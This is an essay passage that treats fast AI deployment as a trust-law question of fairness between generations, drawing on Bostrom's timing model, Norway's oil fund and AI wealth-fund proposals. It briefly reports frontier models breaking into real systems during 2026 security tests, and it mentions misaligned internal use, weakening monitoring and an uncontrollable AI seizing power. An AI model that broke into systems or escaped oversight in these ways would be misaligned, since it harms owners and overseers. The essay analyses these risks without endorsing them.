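In most of these attacks, one company loses data and the rest carry on, so the danger to capital is limited, like losing one ship in a portfolio of a hundred ventures. The convoy problem arises when many organisations depend on the same model or software, because one failure could then hit them all at once. The NCSC's figures do not show that this has happened, but wider use of a few frontier models makes it more likely.

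The hazard also starts before public release. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as exposed passwords. Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through use by customers. A steward who looks only at product launches would therefore miss what may be the most dangerous deployments.

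### Who would bear the loss

A steward who takes a serious risk that everyone would share may be imprudent, but the risk is unfair only if later people would bear the loss while present people take the extra return.

The shipping shares illustrate the difference. If the venture pays the widow £12,000 a year for five years and then collapses, she has received £60,000, which the bond would take fifteen years to pay. If she dies before the fifteen years are up, the shares have left her better off and her children with nothing. But if she had been aboard the ship when it sank, the dividends would not have made up for her death.

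By this test, most of the cyberattacks of 2026 are a matter of prudence. The victims are today's companies, public bodies and customers, many of whom also benefit from AI. Future generations suffer only if the damage lasts, for instance if attackers destroy irreplaceable records or people stop trusting systems they need.

A loss of human control is harder to classify because its timing matters. Benton thought that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist within a couple of years and that humanity might not survive the transition. A catastrophe that soon would fall on nearly everyone who is now enjoying the benefits. Short timelines therefore strengthen the charge of imprudence but weaken the charge of unfairness. If the danger builds over forty years, many of those who took the early benefits will have died before the loss, and the comparison with a widow and her children fits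 much better.

Even in a sudden catastrophe, present and later people would not lose equally. For the chance of a cure, a man of eighty with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a risk that his granddaughter should refuse. Later generations would lose everything, although philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born can be victims. Trust law offers limited help with that question, because the New Jersey court appointed a guardian for great-grandchildren who were already alive, and a remainderman must be born to inherit.

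Fast deployment fits the definitions most closely when the damage leaves later people alive but worse off. They might inherit systems that nobody can inspect, institutions that can no longer hold anyone responsible, or an economy that depends on AI they cannot safely switch off. People today would have had the products and profits, while their successors would have to pay for the missing oversight or live without it. A steward could not easily claim ignorance, since the AI Security Institute has published evidence that monitoring is getting harder.

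### Different deployments, different assets

Fast deployment covers too many activities to be treated as one asset. Different uses of AI deserve different verdicts, just as a trustee would not give a single verdict on all "property".

| Use of frontier AI | Main benefit now | Likely effect on what later people inherit | Closest kind of trust asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and repairs that people can check | Safer software, new results | Adds lasting value | Sound investment |
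| Tutoring led by teachers | Faster learning | Adds skill if pupils do the thinking | Sound investment that needs supervision |
| Agents with wide access to an organisation's systems | Cheaper and quicker work | Depends on whether monitoring keeps up | Building that needs regular repairs |
| Open release of models that are good at hacking | Cheap tools for everyone | Spreads abilities that nobody can recall | Hazardous asset |
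| AI that speeds up the building of its successors | Faster progress for the developer | Shortens the time for oversight and raises the stakes of a failure | Wasting and hazardous asset |

The proofs are different because people do not have to trust the system that produced them. A computer can check every step, and a mistake wastes some effort without endangering anything. This makes a fast pace much easier to defend, and the benefit remains even if the model later turns out to be unreliable.

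AI agents are a more ordinary management problem. A company that lets an agent handle its accounts may save money for years without harm, as long as someone can see what the agent does and stop it. If the company gives the agent more access while monitoring it less well, it is acting like the bank that collected rent but did not enforce repairs.

Open release is hard to judge because defenders also use open models, and a cheap model can be valuable to a school or a small firm, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This hardly matters for a model with modest abilities. The more useful a model is to an attacker, the more its open release resembles an investment that the trustee can never sell. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026, that continuing progress in frontier models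 changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A release that was reasonable a year ago may no longer be reasonable.

The strongest candidate for a hazardous asset is the use of AI to build more capable AI. Calvin's complaints against Anthropic include that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

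None of this shows that automated research has yet done catastrophic harm, but an asset can be hazardous before it fails. The shipping shares are hazardous even in the years when they pay. Unlike tutoring or proving theorems, this use of AI raises the capabilities whose limits currently keep the risk low. It also uses up the time for oversight, and a hidden fault in one model could pass to its successors. These dangers arise together, so a developer cannot spread them across many separate ventures.

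The same automated research could also produce better safeguards, and faster progress could bring forward medicines and other benefits that people badly need now. Amodei argues that a responsible company influences the rest of the industry much more if it stays at the frontier. That argument might justify holding a hazardous asset for a time, as trustees sometimes keep a risky business to sell it well. But it does not make the asset safe, and it is less convincing while outsiders cannot see most of the evidence about how the company manages the risk.

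These uses are also hard to separate. The same model can tutor a child, find a bug for a defender, find the same bug for an attacker, and help design its own replacement, and income from the harmless uses pays for the dangerous ones. A trustee can sell a lease and keep a bond because they are different assets, whereas a laboratory's harmless and dangerous uses come from one model. The laboratory can still decide who may use the model, for what, and how soon.

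## Bostrom's timing model and who gains from speed

A trustee has no conflict to resolve if an investment suits the widow and the children equally well. A steward would have none either if fast deployment were as good for later people as for people now alive, so the duty of impartiality matters here only if the two groups would want different things.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier work on human extinction, worked out when people now alive should want superintelligence to be launched. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. It might kill everyone, or it might cure nearly every disease, including ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

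Bostrom takes what he calls the person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who already exist. He left the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might be born later, for future work, and he told readers online that he might never do that work. In trust terms, the paper covers the income beneficiaries and leaves out most of the remaindermen.

### The bet for people now alive

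The simplest version of the model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

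(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The limit is so high because a successful launch would add so many years of life. If it gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, only 20 more than they would have without it, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 per cent. The limit would rise to about 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

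One reader objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an average also may not show who benefits. If only one person in ten gets the treatment and the rest still have 40 years, the average is 176 years and the limit is about 77 per cent, but nine people in ten are risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

### How long the living should wait

Safety research might reduce the risk, so it is more useful to ask when to launch. Suppose launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

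The average person in the model has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during a year of waiting, and so of missing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. This lowers their chance of a very long life by 2 percentage points. Waiting a year also reduces the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, which raises that chance by 2 percentage points. These effects nearly cancel out, and Bostrom's exact formula gives a best delay of about eight months.

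Rearranging the formula gives the level of risk at which people now alive should stop waiting:

(*m* − *n*) ÷ (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *n* is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and *r* is the rate of safety progress (0.105 if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year). These values give 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

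Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. He discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

| Version of the model | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch in the second case |
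|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| With better life after launch | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| With reluctance to gamble | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting at first lengthens the optimal delay before launch, because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while the life people put at risk is the one they have now. But if life after the launch is much better than life before it, an impatient person wants it sooner, and discounting can shorten the delay instead.

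The best delay is longer when safety research moves at a moderate pace than when it is very fast or very slow. In the simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, but only 1.7 years if it removes nine-tenths, because the work is soon done. If research removes just a hundredth each year, an immediate launch is best for people now alive, since many of them would die before the risk fell much.

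Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test that system. In one of his scenarios, where the risk starts at 20 per cent and such a system is five years away, the best plan is to wait about nine months after it arrives before launching it. If someone could also speed up its arrival, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is dangerous if competition makes developers build the system quickly and then skip the wait.

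The model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year among the 8.2 billion people now alive. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people now alive will not die for decades. Putting the real death rate into the same formula lowers the launch risk from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since people now alive will die faster as they age, but it would still be years.

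Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could make a much longer wait worthwhile. One forum critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. The complaint is fair, because the case for hurrying depends on people having no other way to live longer.

### The critics and Bostrom's replies

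Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people, including Häggström, care about humanity's future after their own deaths. He is 58, so he probably has fewer years to lose than the average person in the model, yet he finds the case for speed abhorrent.

Häggström also criticised Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be a great improvement on a decision by a few companies, but it would not fully solve the trustee's problem. In the Dennis case, the income beneficiaries agreed to the bank's low rents, but this did not help the remaindermen.

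Jan Kulveit made a similar point about preferences on the forum, mentioning people who want their children to have happy lives or do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis he had put off. He would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament.

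Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, humanity would probably be extinct by now. They too were all going to die, so by the same reasoning they should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. People alive today are the remaindermen of those generations and have benefited because nobody took that bet. Bostrom answered that governments already give little weight to people in the far future, or even to foreigners. That may be true, but a trustee cannot defend favouritism by pointing out that it is common.

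One reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. The reader argued that the first is even worse, because the survivors of the second could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He also thought that deliberately killing people might differ morally from letting a technology proceed.

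The most useful criticism came from a reader who rebuilt Bostrom's timing model and calculated what would happen if people now alive gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. The launch would be eleven years away instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of nearly 19.

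This resembles the widow giving up part of the rent to an amortisation reserve. She still does well, and the children are much safer. But the sacrifice is a tenth of the prize only on average, since people who die during the extra ten years lose all of it.

Bostrom says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote it as a general case for speed anyway. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

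### What later people would want

Bostrom took the impersonal view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. As he now summarises it, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

The reason is the possible length of the future. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up only 1 per cent of that time. It would be worth waiting that long to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom wrote that reducing extinction risk by even a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

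These figures depend on humanity becoming safe after the present danger passes. *High Risk, Low Reward*, a reply to this kind of argument, argues that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of surviving this one, as a *Summary* explains. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. Humanity could then expect to last about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add only about five years. That would justify a short delay, but not one of millions of years.

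A more modest calculation measures the conflict better. Bostrom describes an earlier model that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. If the only aim is human survival, the formula for when to launch becomes *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*), where *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and *r* is the share of the AI risk that safety research removes each year. Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent and *r* is again a tenth.

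| Whose interests count | Launch when the risk falls to | Delay if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, in Bostrom's simplest timing model | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People now alive, at the real death rate | about 6% | about 11 years |
| Humanity as a whole, counting only survival | about 0.9% | about 29 years |

If the risk is 5 per cent, people alive today could rationally choose to launch, even on the slower estimate in the second row, but anyone acting for later generations should keep waiting. Judges devised the duty to sell to deal with this kind of conflict between present and future beneficiaries.

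The conflict would disappear if waiting brought no extra safety, because delay would then help nobody. It would also disappear if the risk of extinction from causes other than AI were high enough. That risk would need to be about 0.7 per cent a year, or about 50 per cent over a century, to make the third row equal to the second. Somebody who believes the risk is that high has good reason to think that speed serves later people too.

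### Growth and the value of extra consumption

Greater wealth, like longer life, might justify a risk. The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. According to Houlden's summary, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), in the simplest version of Jones's model the economy grows unusually fast while the AI is on, but people face a fixed chance of extinction every year. Turning the AI off stops both the growth and the risk.

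How long people should run a risky AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years. This would make them about 55 times richer if they survived, but they would face a one in three chance of extinction.

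If each doubling instead adds only half as much as the one before, people should turn the AI off after about four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have faced a total risk of about 4 per cent. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from more consumption but can still lose their life.

This can also create a conflict between the interests of present and later people. If growth of 3 per cent a year continued without the AI, people would be 57 per cent richer in about fifteen years. On the second assumption, they would then have no reason to run the AI even for a year, although their parents had good reason to. Jones also considered an AI that reduces mortality, and Bostrom reports that this greatly increases the risk worth taking. That makes the conflict worse if the AI mostly saves the lives of people who are already old.

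### The case that later people gain too

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, as Bostrom describes it, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they care more about staying alive and less about extra consumption, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth makes this happen sooner, even if it adds some danger on the way.

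For example, suppose humanity must spend 50 years at a dangerous stage, with a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 22 per cent. If faster growth halves the time but raises the yearly risk to 0.8 per cent, the total falls to about 18 per cent. Later people would prefer the faster route, so a steward would have no conflict to settle.

AI might shorten the dangerous stage more directly by helping people defend themselves against other threats. *Differential technological development*, an older essay, applied a simple model to a 2008 survey of people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The results suggested that getting advanced AI sooner could easily reduce humanity's overall exposure to the most extreme risks.

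These arguments work best for dangers that last as long as humanity remains at a certain stage, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons. Hurrying helps much less with a danger that comes from taking a particular step. If ten inventions each carry a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the total risk is about 18 per cent whether people make them in ten years or a hundred, and higher if haste leaves less time to make each one safe. Launching a superintelligence looks more like one of these steps. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's result also assumes good regulation, which a steward cannot take for granted when developers are competing.

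A simpler argument is that later people gain from speed because they inherit the growth. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about 19 times as rich as people today. If ten years of that growth never happen, they will be only about 14 times as rich. A steward should count that loss, but those people would be very rich in either case, and few of them would accept a serious risk of extinction to be 19 times as rich rather than 14. They also gain much less than people now alive from an early cure for ageing, because most of them will be born after the cure arrives, even if it is delayed.

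### The old and the young

Even if people who are never born cannot be victims, old and young people still form two classes of beneficiary because they want different launch dates.

If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then by Bostrom's formula a very old woman with a one in eight annual chance of dying should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 54 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Until ageing raises that rate, she gains no extra years by launching early, and every year of waiting makes the launch safer. She might still want the better life that superintelligence could bring, but she has much less reason to hurry.

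Bostrom recognises this conflict. He expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward. This is a serious argument for speed, because a dying patient has a stronger claim to help than a healthy investor has to a higher return. But the conflict remains, and averaging everyone's life expectancy hides it, just as the high total return on the ten-year lease hid who gained and who lost.

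## Norway's oil fund and proposals to set aside AI income

Young people might object less to a fast pace of AI deployment if some of the early gains were saved for them. Norway does this with its oil, which pays well now but will eventually run out. It extracts the oil and puts the income into a fund that should outlast the oil, instead of spending the money as it arrives.

Norway set up what is now the Government Pension Fund Global in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996, according to Norsk Petroleum's *Management of revenues*, an official account of the country's oil income. By law, the state's whole net cash flow from oil and gas goes into the fund, and only parliament can decide to take money out. The fund's managers invest the money abroad. At the end of June 2026, about 72 per cent was in shares, 26 per cent in bonds, and the rest in property and infrastructure, according to Norges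 Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026).

Since 2001 the government has also followed a spending rule, set out in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Over time, it may spend only what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. The ministry first put the expected return at 4 per cent a year and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21,300 billion kroner, or 3.8 million for each registered resident. Three per cent of that is about 640 billion kroner, or 114,000 per resident, which the government could spend on present needs while the capital kept its purchasing power.

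In trust terms, Norway sells a wasting asset, reinvests the proceeds and pays the income beneficiaries an ordinary yield. Unlike the English courts' 4 per cent, this yield is calculated after inflation. Quincy's school fund lacked that protection.

Lowering the estimate in 2017 meant giving up public spending. At the fund's size at the end of 2025, one percentage point equals about 213 billion kroner of spending a year. A government that cared only about current voters would have been tempted to keep the higher figure.

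Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, says its mission is to "safeguard and build financial wealth for future generations" (*Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026*). In a 2025 review of Norway, the IMF credited the policy with steadily turning oil revenue into long-term financial assets.

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, down 670 billion in three months, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The ministry spreads the effect of large movements over several years, so a bad quarter need not force sudden cuts. By the end of 2025 the state had paid in 5,420 billion kroner more than it had taken out, and the investments had returned 13,457 billion, so most of what later Norwegians stand to inherit is the return on the oil money.

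The arrangement still depends on politicians' restraint, because parliament could spend far more than 3 per cent if it chose. The fund belongs to the Norwegian people, represented by the government and parliament, but people born in 2060 cannot vote yet. The fund gives later Norwegians money in place of oil, but it does nothing for people elsewhere who suffer from the warming caused by burning that oil.

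### Hartwick's rule

The economist John Hartwick showed in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1976) that a policy of this kind can keep consumption per person constant across generations if people invest exactly the rent from a mineral in lasting capital such as machines. Rent here means the price of the mineral minus the cost of extracting it. In a later passage quoted in *Rawlsian Investment Rules for "Intergenerational Equity"*, he wrote that the current generation "converts exhaustible resources into machines". Trust lawyers also use "convert" to describe a trustee selling a wasting asset and reinvesting the proceeds.

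The result needs strong assumptions. Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), in *The Hartwick Rule*, spelled them out:

- Population and technology stay constant, except for new knowledge that people count as part of their investment.
- Markets are competitive, and prices include every harm that one person's activity does to others.
- The price of the resource, after extraction costs, rises at the rate of interest, so that nobody gains by extracting it sooner or later.
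- People follow the rule at all times, not just for a few years.
- Some constant level of consumption is possible in the first place.

Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of machines, which never wear out, and 40 units of oil, which cost nothing to extract. If *K* is the stock of machines and *R* the oil used in a year, output is

*K*^½ × *R*^¼

With this formula, a quarter of output is rent from the oil. People invest that quarter in machines and consume the rest.

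| Year | Machines | Oil used per year | Oil left | Output | Invested | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 120 | 400 | 0.0625 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The oil never quite runs out, because people need less of it as they add machines. A constant level of consumption can last forever only because machines contribute more to output than oil does (½ versus ¼).

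People can also follow the rule and still ruin their successors if they overestimate how much oil they have. Suppose they believe they have about 69 units when they have 40. They would think it safe to consume 9 units a year and invest 3. Each year's investment would match the rent, so the accounts would look sound. After about 46 years the oil would be gone and output would fall to nothing, even with 237 units of machines. Asheim and colleagues built a similar example and concluded that the rule is little help in deciding how much to consume now. A steward has the same difficulty with AI, because nobody knows how much time remains to learn to oversee it.

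The rule cannot sustain output if capital cannot replace what people use up. If every unit of output needed a tenth of a unit of oil, the 40 units would keep output at 10 for forty years, and then output would stop, however many machines there were.

Asheim and colleagues found an important exception for resources that regrow. Suppose industry needs a fixed amount of timber for each thing it makes. People can still satisfy the rule by cutting only as much as grows back and keeping the same stock of machines. They don't need a substitute for timber as long as they preserve the forest.

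Much of what AI deployment might use up is replaceable. Human control over AI is more like the forest, except that it may not be recoverable once lost. Hartwick's reasoning then supports preserving that control rather than using it up and saving the profits.

AI companies' accounts would also be a poor guide to how much to save. Most of their revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff, so it is not rent from using up something that later people would otherwise have. The companies also do not pay for the risks they impose on everyone else, so their prices leave out those risks, which matter most here.

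### Who would share the income

Norway's state had a claim to the oil money from the start, but AI income belongs to private companies. Anyone who wants to set some of it aside must first persuade or compel those companies to hand it over.

In 2020, before anyone knew which AI companies would succeed, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed an early scheme for sharing AI income, the Windfall Clause. A company that signed would promise to give away a share of any profits above a set fraction of world output, and the share would rise with the profits. With a threshold of 1 per cent, for example, a company would owe nothing until its profits exceeded $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever achieved. Such a promise costs little to make early on, but it brings in nothing for years, and no leading AI company is known to have signed one.

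OpenAI's plan could begin much sooner. In April 2026 the company proposed a Public Wealth Fund, to which AI companies would donate shares. According to Semafor, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in mind a mixture of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend, and Trump Accounts, federal investment accounts for children. By July OpenAI was discussing a gift of 5 per cent of its shares to the US government. The Next Web (2026) valued the stake at about $42.6 billion. The talks were very early, and Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

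Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill announced in June 2026, would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares (Fortune, 2026). Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year.

That dividend would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 per cent of the fund. If the fund earned only the 3 per cent after inflation that Norway expects, and the dividend kept pace with prices, about half the fund would be gone in twenty years. AI shares may earn far more, but Norway's rule is not based on returns that high.

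Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) favoured individual accounts over a common fund. It proposed extending the federal accounts that children receive at birth to all working-age adults. Governments could put shares in AI companies into these accounts, though Anthropic did not say how many. Anthropic wanted the expansion to start while unemployment was still around 5 per cent, because savings need time to grow. A $1,000 deposit earning 5 per cent a year is worth about $2,400 after 18 years and $7,000 after 40.

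The framework lists AI wealth funds and levies on AI use only as possible responses if unemployment rises above any historical peak, and Anthropic said it was not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that scenario. Dario Amodei similarly suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a basic income if many people lost work permanently. Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

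Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*, reported that Anthropic had committed $200 million of its own money to research on AI's economic effects and $150 million to fellowships. The $350 million total is about 0.04 per cent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company at the time.

These plans mostly divide AI income between shareholders and the rest of today's public, whereas Norway's rule divides oil income between present and future generations. Sharing a company's gains more widely may be fair for other reasons, but it is like a trustee giving half of one income beneficiary's rent to another, which leaves the remaindermen no better off. A child's account does set money aside for longer, but only for people who are already alive.

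To serve future generations, an AI fund would need a spending limit like Norway's and would have to sell most of its AI shares. A trustee who swapped a lease for shares in the company that held it would not have converted the asset, and a fund full of AI shares would lose its value in the same events it was supposed to insure against. OpenAI's proposal addresses this at least in outline, since Asianet Newsable reported that the fund would invest in "long-term, diversified assets".

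Holding the shares could also create a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of its models. If a delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5 per cent stake. That is a small sum for the United States, but the government would see the loss at once and might never see the benefit of a safer release. The Providence bank had a similar problem when it lent money to a company that leased the trust's buildings. Norway's government also profits from an industry it regulates, but its fund is invested widely enough that the country's savings no longer depend on oil.

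### Spending on safety as a reserve

A company could spend some of its income on keeping AI safe instead of saving it for future generations. In 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, recommended that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this research, left in May 2024, and the company broke the team up. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

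The wording of the pledge was a weakness from the start, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and none of what the company bought later. If the total grew tenfold, the whole pledge would amount to only 2 per cent of it. A reserve fixed in this way shrinks relative to the asset as the asset becomes more dangerous.

The table sets each proposal beside the trust device it most resembles.

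| Proposal | Who pays, and how much | Who holds the money | Status | Closest trust device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign: a rising share of enormous profits | Left open | Proposed in 2020 | Adding surplus income to capital |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Companies that volunteer: perhaps 5% of their shares | US government | Early talks in July 2026 | Conversion, if the fund sells the shares |
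| Sanders's fund | Largest AI companies: 50% of their shares, once | A national fund | Bill announced in June 2026 | Conversion, if the fund sells the shares and limits its dividend |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Government, possibly with AI companies' shares: no amount given | Each account holder | Accounts for children exist; the expansion is a proposal | Payment to younger beneficiaries |
| A third of research budgets | Companies and governments | Whoever pays | Recommended in 2023 | Reserve |
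| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power | OpenAI | Team broken up in 2024 | Reserve |

The Windfall Clause resembles the English rule that gave the widow an ordinary return and added any surplus to capital. Unlike that rule, the clause did not require anyone to keep the money for later generations, so whoever received it could have spent it all at once.

Safety spending is closer to the reserve that the American *Restatement* required for buildings. But trustees usually built up that reserve in cash and let the building wear out, while safety spending is supposed to keep the asset itself in good condition, as if the Providence bank had used part of the rent to modernise the Alice Building before its value fell.

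A proper reserve also has a reason for its size, as Judge McGarey's 2 per cent a year did. Neither a fifth of a company's computing power nor a third of its research budget is based on an estimate of the damage. Such round figures are worth using until somebody has a better measure, because they are easier to check than a vague promise to spend enough. But a company could meet any fixed share by relabelling work it would have done anyway, so an auditor would need to check what the spending had achieved, for instance whether monitors now catch more of the failures that testers plant.

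### Losses that money cannot make good

A financial fund works well when future generations are alive, in control and poorer than they should have been. If using AI agents causes people's skills to decline, for example, the fund can pay for teachers.

Money might shorten the time people need to learn to oversee AI, since it could pay for more researchers. But hiring more researchers would not always speed up the work, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and others need the new model itself.

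A fund is useless against a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose fast deployment brings in an extra $1 trillion a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of human extinction. A steward invests half of that income each year and earns 3 per cent after inflation. If humanity survives for thirty years, the fund will hold about $24 trillion, but the chance of extinction within that time is 26 per cent. Saving the whole $1 trillion each year would double the fund but would not reduce the chance of extinction.

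If the steward instead spends the same half on research that cuts the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, the chance of extinction over thirty years falls to about 6 per cent. Later people would inherit no fund, but they would clearly prefer the lower risk.

Survivors who had lost control of AI might get little from a fund either. Shares are valuable only while courts, banks and companies follow the owner's instructions. A group that used AI to seize power, or an AI system that nobody could stop, would not need to honor the fund's ownership of its shares. Even if the fund still existed on paper, later generations could not use it to buy back control of it.

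A defender of funds could reply that money saved now can pay for protection later. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument that richer societies spend more on safety supports this somewhat. The reply is a good one if most of the danger lies decades ahead, because the fund will have grown by then and people will know more about what to spend it on. If the danger comes within a few years, the reply is bad, because the money would still be in shares and bonds when people needed the research.

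The way a fund collects its money can also affect the risk. If a company had to pay more when outside testers found its models more dangerous, it would have a reason to make them safer, even if the payments went into an ordinary investment fund. A voluntary gift of shares provides no such incentive, and neither does a one-time tax, because the company owes the same amount however it behaves afterwards.

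The steward has to pay for risk reduction before saving for compensation, at least where the possible loss is extinction or a permanent loss of control. Norway could choose the order more freely because its oil wealth was never likely to destroy the people who would inherit the fund. If research cannot lower the risk in time at any price, a larger reserve will not help, and the steward has to change the pace of deployment.

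## Staged release and mandatory waits as forms of conversion

A trustee who sells the shipping shares protects the children without making the ships any safer, because the buyer now bears the loss if a ship sinks. A laboratory cannot protect future people by selling a dangerous model, because the model threatens them whoever owns it, just as Norwegian oil warms the climate no matter who burns it.

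Selling a model could increase the danger, since the seller can keep a copy and the buyer may be less careful. Abandoning it might help, but perhaps not for long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to match its best model within 6 to 12 months. If so, a laboratory that deleted such a model would delay the danger by a year at most and would have less influence over what came next. Dario Amodei argued similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

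This argument suits a company that wants to keep building. Amodei also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so continuing to compete adds to the danger even if the company manages its own models well. The argument only counts against giving the asset up, and does not justify using it as fast as possible. The Providence bank could have modernised the Alice Building without selling it, and a laboratory can change how it deploys a model it keeps.

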